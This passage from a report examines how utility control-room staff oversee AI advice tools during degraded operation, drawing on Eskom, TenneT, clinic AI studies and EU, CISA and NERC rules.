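| 94% of warnings are true, flags 62.5% of dangerous fires | 25 | 15 | 2 | 94% |

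On the first reading, the operator would face hundreds of false warnings, at about the rate at which most of Manzey's participants ignored alarms they could not check. On the third reading, the operator could act on almost every warning but would get no warning for more than a third of the dangerous fires. The 4 per cent figure is older and covers the whole network, so this line may differ.

Eskom does not seem to have published any account of how operators responded to either model. Energize's *Rising lightning activity poses growing risk to transmission networks* summarises Van Rooyen's later lightning research, which is about long-term planning for a different line.

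An older satellite alert system, which did not use AI, is better documented. From 2004, the system texted the staff responsible for a stretch of power line whenever a satellite detected a fire within five kilometres of it. A field worker could phone the landowner, who might be burning old maize or might have lost control of the fire. If the fire was dangerous, the worker told the national control centre, which could move power to other lines if any were available.

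This was a good check because the landowner could see the fire without relying on the satellite. Staff in one of Eskom's seven transmission regions recalled preventing at least 35 trips this way during the 2005 and 2006 fire seasons. This is weak evidence because they had not recorded the trips, and some of those lines might have stayed in service anyway. The last step, rerouting the power, also requires a spare line, so it would be impossible on a grid without one even if the field worker and the control centre both believed the warning.

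The satellite system also sent thousands of alerts a year about fires that never caused a flashover. Frost and colleagues built a statistical model to rank the alerts by temperature, humidity and wind, so that staff could respond to the most dangerous fires first. They report an error of 3.87 per cent on the fires held back for testing. A program that never warned anyone would be wrong about only 2 to 4 per cent of fires in ordinary service, so the model's error rate alone does not show that the ranking would help.

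### More than 200 pilots

Eskom's chief technology and information officer, Len de Villiers, told a conference in March 2026 that the company had 220 AI pilots and that each needed a business case. TechCentral reported that Eskom planned to cut the number to avoid wasteful spending, and that de Villiers wanted each business unit to prioritise "at least three or five". Predictive maintenance was among the most promising uses.

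In July the count was still above 220. Gibson (2026) reported that Eskom also had 20 active AI initiatives, and seven had been scaled up and were "delivering value". The plans included optimal dispatch, real-time balancing, outage prediction and AI assistants for operations staff. Neither report gives the number of recommendations that staff received, rejected or could not carry out. Eskom could keep a pilot through the cuts even if its users ignored it, because a business case could record a saving without these figures.

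De Villiers also described a project, partly using AI, to hold staff accountable through scorecards and metrics. If a scorecard included the share of AI recommendations a person accepts, staff would have a reason to accept advice they doubted, and that share would no longer be useful as evidence. There is no sign in the reports that Eskom does this.

Load shedding in South Africa is over for now, so the chance to study these tools during rolling blackouts there has passed. Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Eskom courts data centre players* that by November Eskom's chairperson was looking ahead to supplying data centres. But in March a committee of the Parliament of South Africa (2026) noted that some communities were still losing power through "load reduction", in which Eskom cuts off particular areas to protect overloaded local equipment. A study of AI advice could start in those communities.

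### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, where the usual problem is congestion, meaning more power on a line or transformer than it can safely carry. Operators can often relieve congestion by changing how lines connect inside a substation, which sends some of the power along another route. This costs little, but there are far too many combinations of connections to try by hand. GridOptions searches them and recommends what to switch over the next 24 hours, as Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool*. Even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 per cent, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025).

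GridOptions shows the operator several strategies, with evidence for and against each. One might remove more of the overload, while another needs fewer switching operations. The tool's developers hope that comparing options will discourage both overreliance and underreliance. The operator makes every decision and arranges the switching. Although its developers call it AI-based, GridOptions screens options by calculating how power would flow, so an operator can test a recommendation in the control room's own simulation software. Operators have no comparable way to test a learned model's estimate of which transformer will fail next.

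#### What the operators thought

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of all eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators. Each filled in a questionnaire and worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often.

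Three of the eight operators then used the tool more freely on a few broader tasks. They gave it 91.7 out of 100 for usability and rated its workload at zero. Trust among all eight was only 69.2. The operators had little experience of AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but they thought AI could help their work. They also gave lower ratings for how well the tool fitted in with their other systems.

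These results show that the operators could use GridOptions, but not that they could oversee it. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no poor recommendations and no busy periods. Two of the three operators in the second round were chosen because they had done very well in the first, and two of the five researchers worked for TenneT. The study does not report how often operators followed the tool's recommendations in real operation.

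#### A forecast that missed 70 megawatts

For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's project at Delft University of Technology, Koster (2025) watched eight operators in a TenneT control room over two half-shifts. The forecasts they used ran only every one to three hours, went out of date quickly, and gave no reason for a predicted problem. The operators wanted better and more frequent data. They spent a lot of time comparing forecasts with live readings, partly because they would be responsible for the decision.

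During one of these sessions, an operator saw the load on part of the grid rise to 110 per cent of its limit, although the forecast showed no congestion there. At 120 per cent the alarms went off, and the operator simulated two ways of rerouting the power, but neither relieved the overload enough. Paying power plants to change their output would have taken too long. The operator therefore isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but left that area without a backup if something else failed. The operator then arranged for two producers to cut their output and looked for the cause, which was a plant producing 70 MW after declaring an output of zero.

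GridOptions takes its data from the same forecasting software. Presumably it would have searched for remedies on a grid that seemed to have no problem, and good explanations of its options would not have revealed the missing 70 MW. The operator found the shortfall by comparing the declared output with a live measurement, and a control room with failed telemetry might not have that measurement.

Operators under pressure also narrowed their attention, sometimes to a single display of line loading, and extra information hindered them. A dispatcher in a chronic shortage may spend whole shifts in that state. If so, a tool for comparing several strategies would suit the quiet hours in the Netherlands better than an evening in Ciego de Ávila.

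*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes letting operators direct the tool's search. An operator could restrict it to one region, require an answer within five minutes, or fix one substation's layout and ask the tool to work out the rest. The tool would also warn when conditions moved outside the limits of an adopted plan. The design would let operators add what they know about the grid, but nobody has tested it in operation.

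### Eye screening in Thailand

The best measurements of how staff use AI advice when they have poor equipment and too little time come from clinics. In Thailand, nurses photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to look for retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They used to send the photographs to a specialist, and results took up to ten weeks. Google built a system that could grade a photograph within minutes and had matched specialists in earlier tests.

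Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics. In the first six months, nurses put 1,838 photographs through the system, which rejected 21 per cent as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken, which made the photographs worse. The study's rules required a patient with a rejected photograph to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital on another day. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the photograph, and some spent time retaking it.

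The system also needed an internet connection. When the connection was slow, each upload took 60 to 90 seconds while patients queued. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 people that day instead of 200.

Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared the patients would have to make an unnecessary trip to hospital. This would appear as low uptake in a count of patients who used the system, although the nurses objected to what would happen after the result. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist would review rejected photographs before anyone had to travel.

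Rejecting a poor photograph is safer than guessing, and a utility's tool should arguably reject stale telemetry too. But the rejections created work for the nurses and patients. A grid tool that withheld advice whenever its data were bad would do so most often on the worst evenings, and dispatchers would have to handle those cases by hand with no warning of how many to expect.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

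Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. With OpenAI, it built AI Consult, which uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit but leaves decisions to the clinician. The software runs automatically at set points, such as when the clinician enters a diagnosis or a treatment. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice that the clinician may open, and red for a possible safety problem that the clinician must view before continuing.

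*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. In a sample of records that independent doctors reviewed, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

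The study also counted how often a visit ended with the last warning still red. For comparison, the software ran silently for clinicians without access. At first the rate was about 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so showing the warnings had made little difference. Penda then had respected colleagues promote the tool, tracked how individual clinicians used it and recognised those who used it well. The rate fell to about 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40 per cent among the others.

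That is good evidence that support from colleagues and managers can change how people respond to the same software. The warnings that clinicians did not act on are harder to interpret. A clinician might leave a warning red because the AI was wrong, because the patient could not pay for the recommended test, or because the waiting room was full. Clinicians could also clear some warnings by adding a missing detail to the notes, without changing the treatment. The doctors who judged the errors worked from those notes, so better record-keeping could account for part of the improvement. OpenAI's involvement is another reason to want an independent trial.

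### From the clinic to the control room

Clinic staff and dispatchers in a degraded system both work with unreliable connections, missing supplies and a queue that grows while they check the advice. The Thai and Kenyan findings about added work and management support therefore probably carry over. Findings about accuracy are less likely to, for several reasons:

| | Clinic | Control room during a shortage |
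|---|---|---|
| Evidence besides the tool's data | The patient, who can answer questions | Often only a phone call to a station or a crew |
| Who bears a wrong decision | Usually one patient | Thousands of customers, and sometimes the whole grid |
| Connection between decisions | Mostly separate | Each one changes the options for the next |
| Judging the advice afterwards | Another doctor can review the record | Nobody sees what the grid would have done otherwise |

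The last difference is the hardest to work around. Penda could calculate an error rate because uninvolved doctors could read the notes and say what should have happened. To judge a dispatcher's decision to cut load, a reviewer would have to simulate the evening without the cut, using telemetry that may have been wrong.

### What an acceptance rate hides

The simplest measure of how staff treat advice is the share of recommendations they carry out. A low share may well indicate distrust or poor advice in a well-supplied utility, but staff in a degraded one may believe the advice and be unable to act on it. The energy analyst Chris Yelland made this point about Eskom, telling ITWeb Africa that AI does not solve old problems "if you don't have the money to buy a spare".

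Suppose that two utilities use the same maintenance tool, and each carries out 40 of its 100 recommendations in a month:

| | Utility A | Utility B |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out | 40 | 40 |
| Agreed, but had no spare part | 20 | 0 |
| Agreed, but had no crew | 15 | 5 |
| Agreed, but could not take the equipment out of service | 10 | 0 |
| Disagreed | 10 | 50 |
| Never opened | 5 | 5 |

Utilities A and B both have an acceptance rate of 40 per cent. But if carrying out a recommendation counts as agreement, Utility A's staff agreed with 85 of the 95 recommendations they opened (89 per cent), while Utility B's staff agreed with 45 of 95 (47 per cent). Clearer explanations or training in AI would waste Utility A's money, because it needs parts, crews and enough spare generation to shut a plant for repair. Utility B has to find out whether its staff or its tool is usually right when they disagree.

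The two causes can also overlap. If the store has no bearings, an engineer who reads for the sixth week that a pump needs one may stop opening the messages. This would look like distrust even though it began with a shortage of parts, and the engineer might also miss a later message about a different pump. No study has followed this change over time, but it would fit experimental findings on alarms that people cannot use.

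A high acceptance rate can also be misleading. WEL Networks in New Zealand complied with an instruction it doubted, and California's dispatchers changed the forecast to correct instructions before accepting them. Staff may also have planned the recommended action before the tool suggested it.

### Recording why advice was not followed

Asking people why they rejected the advice is an obvious remedy, and it has worked on a small scale. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed proposed switching plans to operators and asked whether they would carry them out and, if not, why. They turned the answers into rules for the software, such as limiting the number of switching actions, keeping voltages safe and coordinating with neighbouring grids. The refusals exposed gaps in the model, but would have counted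 against the operators in an acceptance rate.

The interviews took place away from the pressure of a shift and concerned European transmission grids. In a degraded system, the log would also have to show what was possible at that moment:

| What to record | What it separates |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, and the readings and forecast behind it, with their ages | Bad advice from sound advice based on bad data |
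| Whether and when someone opened it | Rejection from never having seen it |
| The person's judgement: agree, disagree or cannot tell | Distrust from inability to act |
| Any check, such as a call or a second instrument | Checked agreement from mere compliance |
| Whether a part, a crew, a permitted outage and the authority to act were available | One kind of inability from another |
| What the person did, including any change to the tool's inputs | Real acceptance from a workaround |
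| What happened next, and how anyone knows | Advice that proved right from advice that nobody could test |

In a hypothetical case, a dispatcher opens a fire warning for a line like Alpha–Beta at 14:05 and phones the landowner, who confirms at 14:12 that the fire is out of control. No other line can take the load, so the dispatcher leaves the line in service, and it trips at 14:40. This would count as an ignored warning in an acceptance rate. A reviewer could see from the fuller log that the model was right, the dispatcher checked the warning and agreed with it, and the grid had no spare capacity.

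An understaffed shift may not have time to keep such a log. If each entry took 20 seconds, logging the 188 alerts in the earlier example of a degraded 12-hour shift would take about an hour. Software can fill in the times and readings automatically, and stores records and crew rosters can be used later to check what was available. The dispatcher would then only need to record a judgement and any check, perhaps for one recommendation in ten, which would take about six minutes a shift.

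People may still choose the safest answer, because "No crew available" is easier to tell a manager than "I did not believe it", especially in a company that scores its staff. Comparing a sample of the answers with the rosters would catch some of these cases, but fewer if the rosters list people who are not really free, as often happens when the same few crews cover every fault.

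## Oversight designs for degraded operation and the rules that apply

A utility can use a log to review why staff did not follow an AI tool's advice, but it has to decide before the shift when the tool may advise, what it may do on its own and who takes over when it fails. Engineers and researchers disagree about how much control to give such tools, and nearly all of them assume a well-supplied system.

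### Automate more, wait, or agree limits first

Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022) argue for more automation in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*. They work for EPRI, Delft University of Technology and the French and Dutch grid operators. They expect weather-dependent generation, thinner margins and closer links between grids to make operation so complex that decisions based mainly on control-room operators' knowledge and awareness "will not be feasible anymore". They would automate repetitive work that adds nothing to operators' understanding of the grid, such as logging and reporting. In time, operators would plan ahead and step in mostly when equipment fails and does not reconnect automatically.

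Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024), a US research centre, is developing machine learning to relieve overloaded operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, says machine-learning recommendations can speed up decisions at critical moments.

The argument from speed is strongest for events that last seconds, because no operator can check a recommendation that fast. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued an alert in 2026 about very large computing loads. It had seen them drop off the grid or oscillate within seconds, leaving "little or no room for real-time responses", according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026).

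But most decisions during an evening power shortage take minutes or hours, and automatic relays already handle those that must be made in seconds. Automation also creates work, because someone has to update its model of the grid, test its settings and repair its sensors. Argentina's network company had engineers and two months to adapt one protection scheme, and the scheme still failed. A utility that is short of dispatchers is probably short of those engineers too. This objection does not rule out the proposal to automate paperwork, because a mistake in a shift report does not cause a blackout.

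The opposite position is to keep AI out until conditions improve. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, quote the engineer Cummings, who wrote that "GenAI is simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". Cummings was writing about weapons and wanted to ban generative AI from controlling them until its hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) could be modelled and predicted. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, is narrower and advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" where computers control physical equipment.

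Cummings's and CISA's reasoning applies to a degraded utility, although neither makes better data and staffing the condition for using AI, and neither would ban an ordinary demand forecast. If a model's errors depend on data whose quality nobody can measure, nobody can say how large those errors will be.

The strongest objection to banning a decision-support tool while its data are unreliable is that the ban may never end. Meanwhile, the dispatcher works alone from the same bad readings, so the fair comparison is between dispatchers with and without the tool under the same faults. Some tools could also help the utility recover, for example by finding frozen sensors for a crew to repair. A ban would be easier to defend if it came with a test for lifting it, such as 30 days in which 95 per cent of important readings arrived on time.

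Dai and colleagues hold the third position, that people should agree on the limits in advance. They argue that software with more freedom to act needs more structure. They would expand its freedom only when each safety property has a measurable signal, a predetermined action and a named person to report problems to. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, apply a similar idea at the French operator RTE. Their AI agents plan and run grid simulations, and an expert approves the plan and any critical action. Picault and Goubet also want to match the available tools to the user's job, so that a planner could alter the network's structure but someone in grid operations could not.

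Limits agreed in advance cover only the situations someone foresaw. California's operators kept the power on in 2001 partly by departing from procedures, which a strict list of permitted actions would have prevented. The evidence is also thin. Dai and colleagues present a conceptual framework, and Picault and Goubet report only preliminary tests on studies done away from live control.

Still, agreed limits can include the strongest part of each rival position. They can let relays act alone in the seconds before anyone could respond, and they can switch off a tool when its data fail. How well this works depends on the design.

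### Withdrawing advice when the inputs fail a check

Before showing a recommendation, the software checks the readings used to produce it. It can test whether each reading is recent, has changed at all in the last hour, falls within a possible range and is consistent with nearby readings. If an important reading fails, the software withholds the recommendation and shows the operator the reason.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. Under the standard, designers should define the conditions in which a system should work, detect when it has left them and trigger a safe fallback. Al-Refai and colleagues also recommend a status display that separates normal, degraded, abnormal and unsafe behaviour. CISA similarly advises utilities to set thresholds for returning to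 non-AI systems.

If a tool's defined operating conditions require normal supply, a persistently degraded system will never meet them. The designers have to define a degraded state in which the tool still works, and test it there.

Deciding which readings count is just as important. Suppose that a tool uses 40 readings, which fail independently of one another, and withholds its advice if any one is bad:

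chance that all are good = (chance that one is good)⁴⁰

| Each reading is good | All 40 are good | The five most important are good |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 67% | 95% |
| 95% of the time | 13% | 77% |

A strict rule would make the tool unavailable a third of the time in a well-kept system and 87 per cent of the time in a worn one. Checking only the five most important readings would keep it available about three-quarters of the time. Real failures tend to cluster because one radio link can carry 20 readings. The tool would therefore be available more often than these figures suggest, but each outage would last longer.

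The best field evidence comes from the Thai eye clinics, where rejected photographs created extra work for nurses. To use such a check, a control room would need a time stamp on every reading, an engineer to maintain the rules, and enough staff to manage without the tool at short notice. During a shortage, the most likely failure is that someone loosens the check's thresholds because they are tired of seeing a blank screen. The check also misses a sensor whose readings drift slowly but remain plausible, as in the earlier tank example.

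### Staged actions fixed beforehand

South Africa's load-shedding stages settle in calm conditions what operators will do under pressure. A utility could set stages for the AI tool as well, so that it does less as data or staffing get worse. A hypothetical scheme for a tool that recommends which circuits to cut might look like this:

| Stage | Signal | What the tool does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
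| A | All important readings are fresh and two dispatchers are on shift | Recommends circuits to cut | The dispatchers |
| B | One important reading is missing, or only one dispatcher is on shift | Shows the next circuits on the fixed rota | The dispatcher |
| C | Two or more important readings are missing | Gives no advice | The dispatcher, from a printed rota |
| D | No dispatcher responds within five minutes | Alerts a neighbouring control room | The neighbouring control room |

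Each row lists the signal, action and responsible person that Dai and colleagues call for. The scheme needs little equipment, but experienced people have to write it, agree on it with the neighbouring control room and revise it when the grid changes.

The evidence for stages is mostly indirect. Stages would have left Transpower's staff with less to improvise in 2021, but their effect on human error is untested.

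A shortage can leave the utility with no usable stage. If the tool is at stage C every evening, the utility has in practice withdrawn it and should ask whether to keep paying for it. Stage D fails if the neighbouring control room is just as short-staffed. Stages also go out of date, as Argentina's protection scheme did, and they don't cover situations that nobody foresaw. Dispatchers therefore need permission to depart from the stages and a quick way to record when they do.

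### A cap on alerts per operator

An operator's capacity for alerts follows from the time available:

cap = minutes free for checking ÷ minutes per check

In the earlier example of a degraded 12-hour shift, an operator had 360 minutes for checks that took ten minutes each, so the cap is 36 alerts. The tool produced 188 alerts, 45 of them true. It would show the 36 it ranked highest and store the other 152 where the operator could still see them. If one of two operators is absent, the tool would show the room half as many alerts.

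The value of the cap depends entirely on how well the alerts are ranked. If ranking doubles the share of true alerts among those shown, from 24 to 48 per cent, the operator finds about 17 real faults instead of the nine found by picking at random. About 33 of the 50 faults still go unchecked, so the cap helps operators use their limited time well but does not resolve the staff shortage.

An experiment with a simulated methanol plant gives some support for filtering alarms, because participants made fewer errors during an alarm flood when the software filtered out non-critical ones. CISA advises operators to compare a tool's false alarms with how often true ones occur. Its sample specification for a generator-maintenance tool requires false alarms to be rare but lets the utility set the number.

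Capping alerts at 36 per shift requires software that can rank them and someone to measure how long checks take. The cap can hide a major fault that ranks 37th, so the most serious alarms should bypass it. If the ranking relies on the failing sensors, a district with poor telemetry could also stay at the bottom of the list for months unnoticed, because nobody checks the hidden alerts. Reserving four of the 36 places for hidden alerts chosen at random would show what the ranking misses, and checking those four would take 40 minutes a shift.

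### Manual fallback with regular drills

When the tool fails, staff return to telephones, printed diagrams and switching by hand. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and advises utilities to include ways of bypassing the AI in their emergency plans. Manual work may also require more people, as the nuclear crews found when they returned to paper procedures.

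NERC's standard EOP-008 requires North America's main grid operators to test their backup for a lost control centre every year and to run on it for at least two hours. The test concerns the building and its systems, but a utility could use the same format for regular drills for an AI tool.

Practice once a year is probably too little for a skill that fades. Five crews of three people, each drilling for two hours a month, would use 360 hours a year, or about a fifth of one full-time job. A utility that can't spare those hours could switch the tool off for one ordinary changeover each week. In Ciego de Ávila, a changeover by hand took 30 to 40 minutes and was part of the job anyway. But a mistake during such practice affects real customers.

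Managers tend to postpone drills when staff are scarce, and they may cut the crew because the tool has made the work easier. A drill on a well-staffed weekday morning would hide the shortage. A drill on a Sunday night with one dispatcher might fail, but the failure would show that the fallback does not work with so few people. The fallback also needs charged radios and diagrams that match the grid, which are easy to neglect while the software works.

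### Automatic action within fixed limits

In this design, the software acts without human approval, but only within limits that people set beforehand. Control room operators have accepted this kind of automation for decades. Marot and colleagues list automatic control of generators, automatic reconnection of lines after a fault, and schemes that respond to the loss of major equipment. These follow fixed rules, and extending the practice to a learned model is a larger step.

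Dai and colleagues describe freedom to act along six dimensions. For a load-shedding tool, a utility might set limits like these:

| Dimension | Hypothetical limit |
|---|---|
| Scope of action | Household circuits on the rota, never hospitals or pumping stations |
| Authority to commit | May disconnect circuits but not reconnect them |
| Speed of action | Waits two minutes for the dispatcher unless the frequency is falling fast |
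| Override | The dispatcher can stop it with one switch |
| Effect on later decisions | Leaves no circuit off for more than four hours |
| Tightness of limits | Cuts at most 50 MW in ten minutes and 100 MW in an hour |

The hourly limit matters most when a sensor fails. Suppose the frequency reading freezes at 49.5 hertz on a 50-hertz grid, and the program cuts 50 MW every ten minutes until the frequency recovers. Since the reading never changes, the program would cut 300 MW in an hour. With the limit, it stops after the second cut, and a person can look into the cause. The limit would be harmful in a real emergency that needed a 300 MW cut, so the fast relays must remain as a separate last defence.

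Dai and colleagues stress that a prompt cannot enforce a limit. Telling a language model never to disconnect a hospital makes the mistake less likely, but a lock in the breaker's controller prevents it whatever the model recommends. CISA advises utilities to limit how much AI controls without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes the control logic, CISA suggests safety thresholds or other sensors to trigger human intervention.

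This design saves operators' time during the event but needs working, remotely controlled breakers that report their position, and an engineer to review the limits after each change to the grid. Chronic load shedding can also weaken automatic protection. If relays are set to disconnect feeders that normally carry 300 MW, and the rota has already switched off a third of that load, only 200 MW remains for the relays to cut. A limit set for normal load can therefore fail during load shedding, so someone has to recalculate it whenever the rota changes.

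### Checking through a channel that shares no sensors

A second opinion is valuable only if it can be right when the first one is wrong. Suppose that an AI tool errs in 10 per cent of decisions and an operator in 20 per cent, independently of each other:

both wrong = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%

Now add a 5 per cent chance of a sensor fault that misleads both. In the other 95 per cent of cases, they err independently as before:

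both wrong = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, or about 7%

The sensor fault now accounts for nearly three-quarters of the cases in which both are wrong. A better model therefore helps less than a better check:

| Situation | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| No shared sensor fault | 2.0% |
| Shared fault in 5% of cases | 6.9% |
| The same, with the AI's own error rate halved | 6.0% |
| The same, with a separate check that catches four faults in five | 3.0% |
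| Shared fault in 20% of cases | 21.6% |
| The same, with a separate check that catches four faults in five | 5.9% |

At a fault rate of 20 per cent, which is conceivable in a neglected system, the operator and the AI together are wrong more often than the operator alone would be with working sensors. The separate check reduces their error rate by almost three-quarters.

The calculation favours the operator by assuming that the AI does not sway their judgement. In the used-car experiment, people who saw only an overall verdict overrode wrong advice 42 per cent of the time and accepted it the other 58 per cent. If dispatchers behaved the same way, they and the AI would both be wrong in 5.8 per cent of cases (0.10 × 0.58), even without a sensor fault. Asking dispatchers to choose before seeing the recommendation would help keep the two judgements independent, though it takes time.

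Settling disagreements also takes time. With the original error rates and sound sensors, exactly one of the two is wrong in 26 per cent of cases. Over 40 decisions a shift, that is about ten disagreements. At ten minutes each, they would take an hour and 40 minutes.

The check can be simple. CISA suggests training staff to compare AI output with other sensor readings, such as voltage or vibration, and with their own senses. Like Eskom's calls to landowners and the New Zealand distributors' own meters, these checks give people evidence from a source the tool does not use.

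Two channels that look separate may rely on the same data or equipment. If a dispatcher telephones a substation and the person there reads the value from the same SCADA screen, the call is not an independent check. For that, the person has to read the gauge on the equipment. Two sensors that share a battery or a radio link will also both fail if the shared part does. A planner can find such weaknesses by asking which single failure would disable both channels. In a rolling blackout, it is often the loss of power, since mobile phone masts stop working when their batteries run out.

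The design needs working gauges, a radio or telephone with its own power, and someone at the other end. In a shortage, that person is the hardest of these to provide. A utility with one mobile crew could use the separate check only for decisions that are hard to reverse or affect the most people, and accept more risk on the rest.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, which could be difficult for a utility with failing sensors.

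These duties apply only if the system counts as high-risk, and the European Commission has proposed a narrow reading for infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists three conditions that must all hold:

- The system's intended use is as a safety component, which directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
- The maker intends it for running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or an electricity, gas, water or heating supply.
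- The organisation using it has the legal status of a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

The same tool could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator but not covered by the rules at a small water company that lacks the status, no matter how few staff the company has.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, puts most of the tools in control rooms outside the high-risk category:

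| Likely high-risk | Likely not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting electricity demand |
| Acting as a pressure sensor in a water system | Warning a control centre of a likely outage |
| Predicting sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Recommending actions as an assistant that predicts consumption |
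| | Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline |

It is hard to tell which column a tool belongs in. Another draft example excludes a tool that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, because it only enriches the operator's decision. The draft also excludes a tool that forecasts grid imbalances, although the Commission accepts that its failure could affect grid stability. Picault and Goubet treat human oversight as something the Act requires for AI in power grids, but under this draft the Act would not require it for many such tools.

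The exclusions often depend on other safeguards. The outage-warning tool is exempt because it is "only one measure" among several, and the pipeline tool is exempt because separate safety systems keep working. In a persistently degraded system, those safeguards may be out of service. A warning tool can then become the control room's only protection, but it is still classified by its maker's intended use. The draft seems to offer no way to reclassify a tool as high-risk because the equipment around it has decayed.

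A court could take a different view, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also says its examples may be updated.

#### The delay to December 2027

An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for AI in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the legal site Mondaq. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26.

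The delay has a lasting effect on tools that utilities install now. According to McCann FitzGerald, a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A utility that keeps retraining an old model on data from a deteriorating grid will have to judge whether the changes are significant, and it has an incentive to decide that they aren't.

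Cuba, South Africa, Nigeria and Pakistan are outside the EU. The Act may influence the products their utilities buy from European suppliers, but it does not give the utilities' dispatchers a right to trained colleagues.

### CISA and NERC

CISA's guidance is voluntary and covers far more of the tools in this field because it does not depend on a high-risk label. It applies to machine learning, language models and AI agents in any equipment that controls a physical process. CISA advises utilities to consider first whether an established technology would do the job and whether they have the capacity to maintain an AI system. A short-staffed utility may have to drop the project because it lacks that capacity.

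CISA also recommends asking suppliers whether a product works without a constant internet connection and whether the operator can switch its AI features off. Both capabilities would be useful where links fail every evening. The guidance calls it an "open question" whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for industrial control. It assumes an organisation with security teams, test equipment and regular reviews. A utility that cannot fill its shifts would have to choose a few of the measures, and the guidance does not rank them by priority.

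NERC's main oversight rules predate the current AI tools. Its standard TOP-010 requires transmission operators to have procedures for judging the quality of their real-time data and for showing that quality to control-room staff. They must also have a monitor that warns staff when the alarm processor fails, which FirstEnergy lacked in 2003. PER-003 requires certified people in real-time operating positions. These standards bind the main grid operators in North America and apply whatever software produces the advice. NERC's 2026 alert on computing loads set out seven actions and asked grid companies to respond by 3 August, but it concerns AI more as a source of demand than as a source of advice.

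### When the required overseer is absent

All of these rules take for granted that someone is on duty. They differ in what remains if nobody is:

| Rule | Force | If the overseer is absent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 | The utility fails in its duty to assign someone, but neither article sets out what the system should then do |
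| CISA guidance | Voluntary | A return to conventional automation or manual work when the AI performs badly, with no trigger for missing staff |
| NERC standards | Binding in North America | A backup for a lost control centre, but PER-003 offers no substitute for a certified operator |
| South Africa's load-shedding code | National code | National control, and then automatic relays, can act when other control rooms would be too slow |

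The South African code comes closest to an answer, although it is about power cuts. Its sequence works whether a control room is slow to respond because the staff are busy or because nobody is there.

Regulators can also relax the rule. In March 2020, when the pandemic threatened to leave control rooms short of staff, NERC and the US energy regulator announced that they would accept its effects as a valid reason for lapses in operator certification until the end of that year. This was sensible for a temporary emergency. If a staff shortage lasts for years, repeated waivers would leave the requirement formally in force but the operator positions unfilled.

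A workable rule would specify what happens when nobody replies to a recommendation. Waiting is usually the safe default for a pump repair, but if the frequency is collapsing, the relays have to act without a reply. A recommendation to cut power to a particular neighbourhood lies between these cases, because waiting may endanger the grid and acting may cut off a pumping station that the tool wrongly lists as a spare. For such cases, the utility could set a time limit, name a second control room to contact when it expires, and fall back to the fixed rota if that room does not answer either. These rules take only a few lines in a procedure, but someone has to write them while there are still enough people on shift to discuss them.
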